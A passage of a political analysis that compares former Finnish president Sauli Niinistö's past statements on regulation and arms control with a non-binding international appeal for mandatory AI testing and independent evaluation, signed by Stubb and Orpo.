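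The appeal is not binding either. The leaders called for mandatory tests without saying which law would require them, and they asked UN members only to "explore" an institution. Neither the United States, home of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, nor China was among the first signatories. The Commission's signature may carry more weight than most because the EU already has its AI Act.

Niinistö had made none of these demands for AI. He had asked companies to help governments with security, whereas the appeal would have outsiders check the companies' work. His April 2023 request for international regulation was similar to the demand for common standards, but it did not mention AI. The proposed institution resembles the arms control he admired, in which states agree on limits and verify that everyone keeps to them, but the new treaties he called for in 2019 were nuclear arms treaties.

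The leaders wrote that AI "must be developed and used in line with international law", which resembles Niinistö's wish in 2023 that it be developed and used in line with "our own values". The two standards are very different. Allies can share values and use them to set themselves apart from rivals, but international law is supposed to bind the rivals too, and an agreement on loss of control would achieve little without them. The similar wording is not evidence that Niinistö influenced the appeal, since the phrase is common in diplomacy and the appeal does not mention him.

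Niinistö spoke before the incidents of 2026, but the comparison with Stubb still makes the narrow powers of his office a less convincing excuse for speaking so generally. Stubb has the same powers, yet he asked for mandatory testing and independent evaluation in an international appeal that Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, also signed.
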